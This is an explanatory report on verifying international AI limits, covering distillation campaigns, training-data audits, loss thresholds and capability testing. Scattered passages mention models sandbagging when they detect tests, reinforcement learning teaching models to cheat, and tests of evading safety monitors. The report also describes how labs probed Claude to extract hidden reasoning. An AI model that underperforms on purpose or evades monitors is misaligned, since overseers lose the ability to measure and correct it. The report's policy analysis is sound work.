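In distillation, a "student" model learns from answers supplied by a "teacher" model. The DeepSeek-R1 paper compares this method with reinforcement learning, using a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47.0 percent of the AIME problems. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same model on the 800,000 examples prepared for R1, it solved 72.6 percent.

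The better result also needed little computation. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, one pass over 6.4 billion tokens takes a model of this size about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would start monitoring training at 10²² FLOP, about eight times as much. Training on 400 billion tokens of a teacher's answers would take 7.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is still below the draft's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training.

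The student's compute count leaves out the operations that trained the teacher. Drafters could include some of them, but it isn't clear how many. If a student inherited the teacher's full count, a developer who trained on ten sentences from a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have exceeded almost every proposed limit. Text written by AI is also common on the web, so most new models have learned a little from older ones, even when nobody planned it.

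Developers can do more with a teacher model than collect its answers. CNAS also describes developers who extract a model's step-by-step reasoning, have it clean their datasets, or use it to grade a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether the student has correctly converted a large program to another programming language takes a very capable model. A developer who uses a strong model as a grader benefits from its training without copying any of its answers.

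Some people in the field doubt that copied abilities are as good as the originals. Microsoft AI (2026) avoids distillation in its own model because, it says, imitation is faster but produces a model that is less robust and harder to steer. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not last as providers get better at blocking the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Both points matter more to a company that wants to lead the field than to a verifier who wants to keep a known ability from spreading, because a student model somewhat worse than its teacher may still be dangerous.

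MIRI's draft would halt large training runs but let companies keep serving the models they already have. A small developer could therefore keep training a model on the outputs of those existing models for years.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gave the first detailed figures. The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

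By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, and the numbers had grown. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives figures for five of them. The last column shows the total divided by the length of the period.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
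| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

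The American government accused Moonshot of distillation before OpenAI did. In July, after Kratsios had accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, OpenAI's president said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had learned from OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

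DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson who called the American claims groundless. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies.

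Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method, but objects to the fake accounts and the lack of permission. It identified the companies from network addresses, payment methods and other account records. Industry partners confirmed some of the cases, but Anthropic holds most of the evidence and competes with the companies it accuses. The dispute over permission matters little for a compute regime, because a student model learns as much from its teacher with permission as without it.

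Nobody knows how much the copying helped. CNAS points out that a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a current model. Chinese models do relatively well on programming benchmarks and worse on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this pattern, but so could developers focusing their limited resources on programming.

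### Keeping and checking a record of the data

The least demanding control is to have developers keep a log of what each model was trained on, which inspectors could ask to see. The EU already requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and China allows only training data from lawful sources, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes. A summary helps an inspector decide what to ask about, but a developer who trained on forbidden data can leave that data out.

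Inspectors need evidence that the declared data produced the model before they can rely on a log. Shavit's original design for monitoring chips left this problem open. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a partial solution in which the developer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

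Before training starts, the developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes into one number, which determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing a single item completely changes the order, so a developer can't train on forbidden data and then search for an innocent dataset that would fit the same checkpoints.

The inspectors then use the fact that a model briefly memorises what it has just read. For an item d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

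memorisation(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

The value is high when the model predicts the item unusually well. It normally jumps at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the item, then fades. If the developer invented the checkpoints or skipped some of the data, the jumps are missing. Testing 1 percent of the items adds about 1.3 percent to the compute of the original run. If something looks wrong, inspectors repeat that segment of training and compare the resulting weights.

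Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The tests detected checkpoints spliced together from two different runs, checkpoints faked by averaging, and missing data. Undeclared extra data is harder to catch because inspectors can't test for text they don't have. When the team added 5 percent computer code to one segment, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and retraining confirmed the problem. But the method would miss a modest addition confined to a few segments.

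A short calculation shows why. If a cheat adds data in m segments and inspectors repeat a randomly chosen fraction f of all segments, they miss every altered one with probability of about

(1 − f)^m

To have a 90 percent chance of catching additions spread over 100 segments, inspectors must repeat 2.3 percent of the training. If the additions are in only ten segments, inspectors must repeat 21 percent, which would be far too expensive for a large run. Copied model outputs are well suited to being hidden in a few segments because a few billion tokens can be enough. Declared fine-tuning is easier to check, since inspectors could repeat the whole 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP stage in the earlier example on eight H100s in less than five days.

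The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own data during training, so nobody can fix the data's order in advance. This is a serious gap now that so much capability comes from reinforcement learning. The method also gives no mathematical guarantee, requires hardware similar to the developer's, and exposes the data, code and weights to the inspectors. Choi and colleagues suggest running the tests on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, and the neutral data centre in the design by Harack and colleagues could host them. In 2026, Scher still judged that such proofs need more research before anyone can use them.

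### Limits on kinds of data

With a reliable record, an agreement could restrict the data used to train a model. Scher lists limits on how much AI-generated text is used, which models may generate it and which subjects it may cover. Inspectors would sort the declared data by type and run programs that try to recognise machine-written text.

Such limits are hard to design. Scher's 5 percent cap on code would allow a model trained on 10 trillion tokens to use 500 billion tokens of code, nearly 80 times the size of the whole set that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A developer could fill that allowance with the best code available and lose little capability. A cap on the absolute number of tokens would be tighter, but it would still count excellent code and copied boilerplate equally.

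Rules based on subject matter have a different weakness. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distilling a frontier model can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The student apparently becomes better at reasoning in general, which it can apply to other subjects. It does not pick up the teacher's refusals to help with dangerous requests. If these results hold for other models, removing biology from the copied text would not be enough to keep the student safe.

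Limits on generated text would address the problem more directly, but honest developers also depend on such text to teach models to follow instructions and to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. A limit that allowed a company to distil only its own models would protect its business but would not slow the spread of the ability much, because someone could steal or publish the small version.

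### Controlling access to strong models

A regime can guard the model being copied instead of inspecting the model trained on its outputs. Companies that sell access to strong models could check customers' identities, limit how much each customer can use and look for signs of copying.

Usage limits on individual accounts won't achieve much alone. In a letter to American lawmakers reported by Lawfare, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days to more than 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, as many as an ordinary busy customer might make. A limit low enough to stop such a campaign would make the service useless for programming.

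Providers therefore have to notice when many accounts are part of the same operation. A single request for help with analysing data looks harmless, but tens of thousands of similar ones from hundreds of accounts suggest somebody is collecting training examples. CNAS groups the clues into what customers ask, who they claim to be, where their traffic comes from and how they behave over time. Resellers, known in China as transfer stations, can disguise most of these clues. They buy or steal credentials, send traffic through many countries and mix requests meant for copying with ordinary ones. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

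Responsibility is also divided. Customers can reach Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon promises not to show their requests to the model's developer. Routing services spread one customer's requests over several providers. American companies are unsure whether antitrust and privacy laws allow them to share what they see. CNAS recommends official guidance on this, a shared database of hashed warning signs, and sanctions against resellers.

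Technical defences have had some success. Anthropic claimed in October that new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 percent less data to harvest, while blocking harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases, according to EconoTimes. But even 1 percent of a big campaign may be useful. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the same length per exchange, 1 percent of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would contain 14 to 38 billion tokens, more than twice the size of DeepSeek's fine-tuning set.

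Copiers also adapt to providers' defences. Many providers hide a model's full reasoning because it is good training material. According to Anthropic, one laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to see which would reveal Claude's reasoning, and then used the successful ones on a larger scale. Others asked the model to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Laboratories can also avoid the provider by buying saved conversations from resellers, whose customers often don't know that their conversations have been saved.

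Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Restricting the strongest models to a few vetted customers is probably both the most effective control on access and the one that most hurts people who would have put those models to good use. None of these measures protects a model with published weights, whose owner can't even tell who is copying it. If a developer trains a model on a closed model's outputs and then publishes the new model's weights, others can train on that model's outputs without restriction.

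### Whether data can be governed like chips

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, argue that data can be a means of control, not only a source of privacy and copyright disputes. Data affects which abilities a model acquires, whereas the count of operations can be the same for a model trained on poetry and one trained on virology. They propose that data producers plant unique strings in their data to reveal unauthorised use, that those who assemble datasets filter out dangerous material, and that developers report what data they use. They also propose that companies selling data check their customers and that everyone secure valuable datasets better. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) adds that rules about data should remain useful longer than rules about model size, because the risk doesn't always come from the largest models.

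However, data mostly lacks the properties that make chips governable. At about four bytes per token, DeepSeek's fine-tuning set would take up some 26 gigabytes, which fits on a phone, so no satellite or customs officer will find it. Data is also so easy to copy that a government confiscating a dataset can never be sure, as it can with a chip, that the owner no longer has it. Inspectors can easily count a dataset's tokens, but they can't tell much from the count about what a model will learn from them.

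Some kinds of training data are easier to oversee because their supply is concentrated. Anyone can collect web pages, but only a few companies run the strongest teacher models, and specialised firms produce much of the expert material and many of the graded tasks that American developers buy. Those suppliers could check their customers much as a chip maker can. This advantage shrinks as open models become good enough to generate similar material. Thakur and Hausenloy, in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, warn that synthetic data could undermine the governance of both data and compute.

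*The Conscience Fallacy* proposes that inspectors check data as it enters a monitored cluster. Data may be hard to police in storage, but training on it at frontier scale takes compute that verifiers can detect. Checking data at the cluster works for large, declared runs. It doesn't help with a student model that somebody fine-tunes on eight chips in an office, and distillation makes such models more capable.

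Inspection would also expose trade secrets and personal information. Developers spend heavily on private datasets, and a rival who learned what was in them could save years of work. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi obtained training material by feeding Claude their own users' conversations, which included names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. An accurate log of the training data would have to include those conversations. Hashes let a developer commit to a dataset without showing it to anyone, but an inspector who wants to know whether a text is dangerous or machine-written has to read it or trust a program to do so.

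## Measuring capability directly as a check on the inputs

Better algorithms and better data are hard to find on a developer's computers, but both make the finished model more capable, and verifiers can test its capability. If a developer's new model does much better than its last one and the declared compute has hardly changed, some unmonitored input must have improved, and verifiers can start asking questions before they know which one.

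### Working back from a test score

Suppose a model's score S on an index of capability rises by k points each time the natural logarithm of its training compute C rises by one. Declared compute then leaves part of any gain unexplained:

unexplained gain = (S₂ − S₁) − k × ln(C₂ / C₁)

Ho and colleagues estimated k on a scale they built by combining many benchmarks, and Epoch AI now publishes an index based on the same method. If we convert their estimate using the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both scales, k is about 3.8 points on Epoch AI's index, or roughly 9 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

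Suppose a developer declares one run of 10²⁵ FLOP and a later one of 2 × 10²⁵, and the score rises from 140 to 150. The extra compute accounts for 2.6 of the ten points. Producing the other 7.4 through compute alone would take a further sevenfold increase. That factor could be anywhere from about 4 to 40, because Ho and colleagues got different values of k from different generations of Llama models. With any of those values, most of the gain came from something other than declared compute.

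A model may score higher than its declared compute predicts because the developer found a better training method, bought better data, copied a stronger model's outputs or used chips it didn't declare. The developer may also have tuned the model to the test questions or let it reason for longer. Verifiers can guard against tuning by writing new questions, and against longer reasoning by fixing the inference compute for each answer. If the score is still higher than predicted, they have to examine the code, the data log and the chips.

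The check can be no more reliable than the measure of capability it relies on. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about which measure to use.

### What pretraining loss measures

During pretraining, a model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really did come next, its loss is

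L = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ) / n

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so this model has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI calls the loss "log-perplexity".

Loss falls in a regular way as training runs grow. A chart that the podcast CoRecursive reproduces from a 2020 paper on scaling laws shows it falling as a power law in compute, in the amount of data and in the number of parameters. With A for the efficiency of the developer's methods and data, one can write this roughly as

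L = L₀ + B × (A × C)^(−α)

where L₀ is the part of text that no model could predict, and B and α are constants. A developer who doubles A gets the same loss as one who doubles C.

A limit on loss would automatically allow less compute as training became more efficient. If better methods and data made pretraining six times as efficient, a developer would reach the limit with a sixth of the compute and have to stop there. The limit's drafters would not have to guess the yearly efficiency gain in advance, as they would for a falling compute threshold.

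### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of text, and that the many later techniques mostly harness that intelligence. As Kaplan summarises the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough.

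Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although he expected them to give competitors a clearer view of the company's position. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of 37 percent and the later model 47 percent.

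Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. Drafters might set a limit there, but a regulator can predict the next model's loss much better than its abilities. Nobody knew beforehand what a model could do at 0.76, as Eliezer Yudkowsky objected when the figures came out (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Loss still has a practical advantage over most tests, because developers can forecast it from smaller runs and measure it during training. They could stop a run as it neared the limit, whereas a test of finished models would come too late. Mowshowitz also quotes a METR employee, writing as Tenobrus, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

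### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

The published figures give the losses of 13 models on unseen text from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written with Tom Cunningham for METR, fits two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, about seven times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model.

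A developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the new pace, compared with nearly three years at the old one. Anyone planning a limit needs to know whether the new pace will last, which depends on what caused the speedup.

Automated research is one possible cause, since AI systems now do part of the work of improving pretraining. If it caused the break, the pace could stay high or rise further as those systems improve.

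*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the human research it had accumulated, and then did a series of larger runs on chips it already had. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

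Mowshowitz finds some support for this in OpenAI's own chart, which shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A company that made so little progress in that time would have a lot of catching up to do. If catching up is the main cause, extending the line of 0.156 a year into 2027 would overstate OpenAI's progress.

The break could also be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz, who thinks this is unlikely, reports that Toby Ord raised the concern and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Even if the chart doesn't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, that change can't explain a break in 2026, because OpenAI made it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

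Two capability indices, including Epoch AI's, show no matching break. METR offered a possible explanation in a research note on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). It proposed that models differ in how much they gain from using additional output tokens before they answer. This skill affects benchmark scores but not pretraining loss, so the two can diverge. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews research notes less thoroughly than its main reports.

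### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and listing three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, as Kaplan showed using OpenAI's own models. The table combines Epoch AI scores with figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) took from Kaplan's post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal index | Epoch AI's public index |
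|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index, mostly because of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

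Because loss gives only a lower bound on capability, a verifier can treat a low loss as good evidence that a model is strong, but can't conclude from a high loss that it is weak. The loss of OpenAI's models was nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while the company's score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153. This undermines the idea that later training merely harnesses what pretraining put there, at least if that means pretraining fixes how far a model can go.

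Kaplan's next drawback, as oaoage explains, is that developers can shift the measured loss through choices in training and testing. OpenAI's test set is code, so a model pretrained on more code will do better on it without being much better at anything else. A developer under a limit would want its model to do worse on the test, so it could leave the best code out of pretraining and add it in a later stage, after the inspectors had measured the loss.

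How a model divides text into tokens also affects its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total −ln q of 90 each. If one divides the page into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.13. The lecture notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution* warn against comparing perplexities across vocabularies for this reason. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes most of the problem, but the companies would still have to agree on the text. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own data and code, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but not their heights.

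Even on identical text, a model with a lower loss can make more mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity won't always be the more accurate one. For example, on questions with two possible answers, a model that always gives the correct answer a probability of 55 percent gets every question right, with a loss of 0.60. A model that gives the correct answer 99 percent on nine questions out of ten and 1 percent on the tenth gets one in ten wrong, but its loss is only 0.47. Averages over large amounts of varied text are less likely to mislead this badly, but the example shows why a small difference in loss isn't enough to rank two models.

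The third drawback is that limits change developers' incentives. If a regime limits pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller pretrained models, and Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous. Because reinforcement learning rewards results, it can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic also points out that companies waiting at the limit could use the time to look for better ways to train (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

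These objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's proposal to use loss together with other measurements. Kaplan doesn't reject coordination, and he supports sharing loss data. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants to replace the single limit with three measures: a score for the finished model (such as Epoch AI's index), tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research.

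### Scoring finished models

A benchmark index covers everything that affects a finished model's score, including reinforcement learning. When reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. OpenAI's loss showed no similar change at the time, so a verifier who watched only loss would have missed the acceleration. Watching only the index could have meant missing the break in pretraining in 2026. It is better to track both, and a gap between them is a clue about which stage of training has improved.

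An index needs constant upkeep because a typical benchmark is useful for only one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The scores are also imprecise. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 on Epoch AI's index, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, that interval spans about five and a half months of progress, so people could dispute whether a model had crossed a limit set on the index.

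The spacing of the points also depends on assumptions in the statistical model, so a rise from 130 to 140 isn't necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. This is another reason to treat the sevenfold figure in the earlier example as rough.

The choice of tests can affect whether progress appears to be accelerating. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found none in the one based on WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. Progress may have sped up mainly on the kinds of task that developers train for. If so, an index made mostly of such tasks would exaggerate general progress, though it would be accurate for those tasks.

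Developers can also optimise for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, and it runs its own evaluations to reduce the effect. Companies currently want high scores, but under a limit they would want low ones, so verifiers would have to look for deliberate underperformance. There is much less experience with detecting that.

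Companies' private indices are harder to check. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores shouldn't be compared directly with the public ones. The scores in the table happen to be close, but outsiders can't recalculate Anthropic's.

Like a break in loss, a break in a capability index doesn't show what caused it. METR's assessment of Anthropic attributes most of the company's recent acceleration to AI assistance. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests another explanation. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration might be the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. That would be a one-time increase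 in pace, whereas AI assistance could keep increasing it. Verifiers couldn't tell the two explanations apart from scores alone, so they would need Anthropic's records of how it trained each model.

### Testing for a particular danger

An overall score is a poor guide if the parties are worried about one particular ability. A model could be mediocre on average and still be good at finding flaws in software or planning work with a pathogen. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities test for these abilities directly. For cyberattacks, testers might give a model some tools and a copy of a network, and record how far it gets. For biology, they might compare how well people with little training do with and without the model's help.

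These tests come closest to measuring the dangers an agreement is meant to prevent, and they work whether a model's ability came from more chips, a new algorithm or copied data. If a model trained just under the compute threshold shows a dangerous ability on one of them, the threshold is too high for that danger. Kaplan's proposed tests of whether models can evade monitors also belong in this group, because a model that can avoid detection could undermine the rest of the oversight.

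Capability tests are expensive, and each covers a narrow range. A full programme would need experts in every field the parties worried about, and some results would be too dangerous to publish. Another government would then have to trust the testers' summary of those results or send its own experts.

### Measuring how much research AI does

The last of Kaplan's three measures, AI's share of the research, could give early warning of faster algorithmic progress. If that share rose, a verifier could start reviewing the threshold more often without waiting for a new model to appear.

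In September 2026, Anthropic published three measurements of its own work: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it can oversee AI agents on its systems, and how it divides its compute. The figure that drew the most attention was that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic expects the numbers to change if companies agree to coordinate their pace.

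OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two months later, covers more measures. It reports how much the company's staff use AI agents and what this costs relative to human labour, where researchers spend their time, how many lines of code they change, how many experiments they run, and how OpenAI's models score on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index.

Most of these numbers measure activity, so a company could double the lines of code it changes without finding a better training method. The 26 percent also depends on what counts as a piece of work and what counts as leading it, so a company could lower its figure by having a person approve each plan. Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes a common way to track the automation of AI research. O\*NET is the American government's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. A shared list of research tasks would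 at least let verifiers compare a company with others and with its own past.

These measures are most useful when read alongside the unexplained gain in capability. If AI's share of research and the unexplained gain both rise, automation is a plausible cause. If only the unexplained gain rises, verifiers have more reason to ask about data, copied outputs or hidden chips.

### When a test finds nothing

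A successful test proves that a model can do something, but a failed test doesn't prove that it can't. Suppose a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a dangerous task. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which stays above 5 percent for any p up to about 3 percent. The testers can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only success rates above about 3 percent. At a 3 percent success rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would expect about 30 successes.

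The calculation also assumes that the eventual user gets no more out of the model than the testers did. A user might write a better prompt, supply better tools, allow longer reasoning or train the model a little further. Testers can try all of these, but they can't try methods that nobody has invented yet, so a model that passed every safety test may later become dangerous even if its weights don't change.

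Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because the simulated setting looks fake or a task looks like a trap. A model that can make this distinction could deliberately do badly, and a developer under a limit might train it to. Pretraining loss is probably less vulnerable to this, since the raw model only has to predict the next token. A dishonest developer could still submit a weaker model for testing, but compute monitoring helps prevent this because fingerprints taken from the chips can show whether the tested weights came from the declared run.

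Except for loss, these measures also come late, because they need a finished or nearly finished model. By then, somebody could steal the weights. Staff may also have used the model for months before outsiders test it. Faisal reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. That would give testers some time, but the developer would still have the model.

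Public capability indices cover few unreleased models. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has results from at least four benchmarks, and outsiders usually can't run benchmarks on an unreleased model. Anthropic's loss curve includes internal models, and its lowest point represents the most capable system the company uses internally. But Anthropic chose to disclose that model, and a company that wanted to hide one could leave it out.

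Evaluators working inside the company would have a better view. Anthropic plans to bring in people from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require something similar.

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show how far such access went in 2026. The team didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica points out, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. In return, METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended heavily on it, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing. A treaty would need stronger terms, because a rival government is unlikely to accept a conclusion when the inspected company has removed most of the supporting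 evidence.

None of this works on a developer who has declared nothing. Someone who trains a model on a hidden cluster won't submit it for testing or report its loss, so verifiers will learn what it can do only if they find the chips, hear from an informant or see the model in use.

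## Comparing complete designs

A workable regime has to combine several checks, because verifiers who watch only chips miss better algorithms, and those who only test models miss developers who don't submit any. Published proposals combine these checks in very different ways. Their designers disagree most about whether to leave AI research alone, ban it, publish it or limit the chips that companies use for it.

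### A cap that experts keep revising

Al Ramiah and colleagues would cap the size of training runs and leave research unrestricted. They don't settle on a number, but note that regulatory proposals often set the threshold for closer scrutiny at figures such as 10²⁵ FLOP. Some chips would stop after a set number of operations, and others would need a licence. A global register would record who holds chips and key components, and governments would limit production and exports. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to income tax, where a government writes the tax code, withholds tax from wages, and later audits the returns. In the same way, regulators would set the cap, the chips would block most forbidden runs, and inspectors would search the logs for any that got through.

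They describe the pause as temporary and expect better designs and training techniques to soon make any fixed threshold outdated. The cap therefore works only while their expert panel keeps lowering it, and only against developers whom verifiers can find. About 800 chips, each running at 40 percent of a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. That is less than a tenth of the detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Even when first imposed, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would restrain large declared companies but not a developer willing to train for a year on hidden chips.

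### A halt that includes research

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues closes more of that gap. It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring above 10²², and moves every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored site. These limits fit together reasonably well, because 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

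The ban's compute limit is low enough to rule out training some models that already exist, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better methods will make models trained within any limit more capable before an agreement takes effect. Their proposal would also restrict research into more capable or more efficient general-purpose AI.

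Scher and colleagues think their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today, but that further advances in AI could weaken it. It is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. It could end, for example, once alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years. Scher and colleagues believe a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short.

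Without wide participation, the halt would be much shorter. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft agreement people would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and investors would lose money. The draft leaves existing chips in use so that people can keep using today's models. A country that broke the agreement could therefore start a large training run quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give other countries much more time to respond.

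### Making the research public

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend nearly the opposite policy on research. Under their Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, monitor each other's large data centres and make almost all AI research public. They present the plan as a detailed story in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote it, recommends the deal but doesn't expect governments to adopt it. The ten-year delay is the group's forecast of what would happen if they did.

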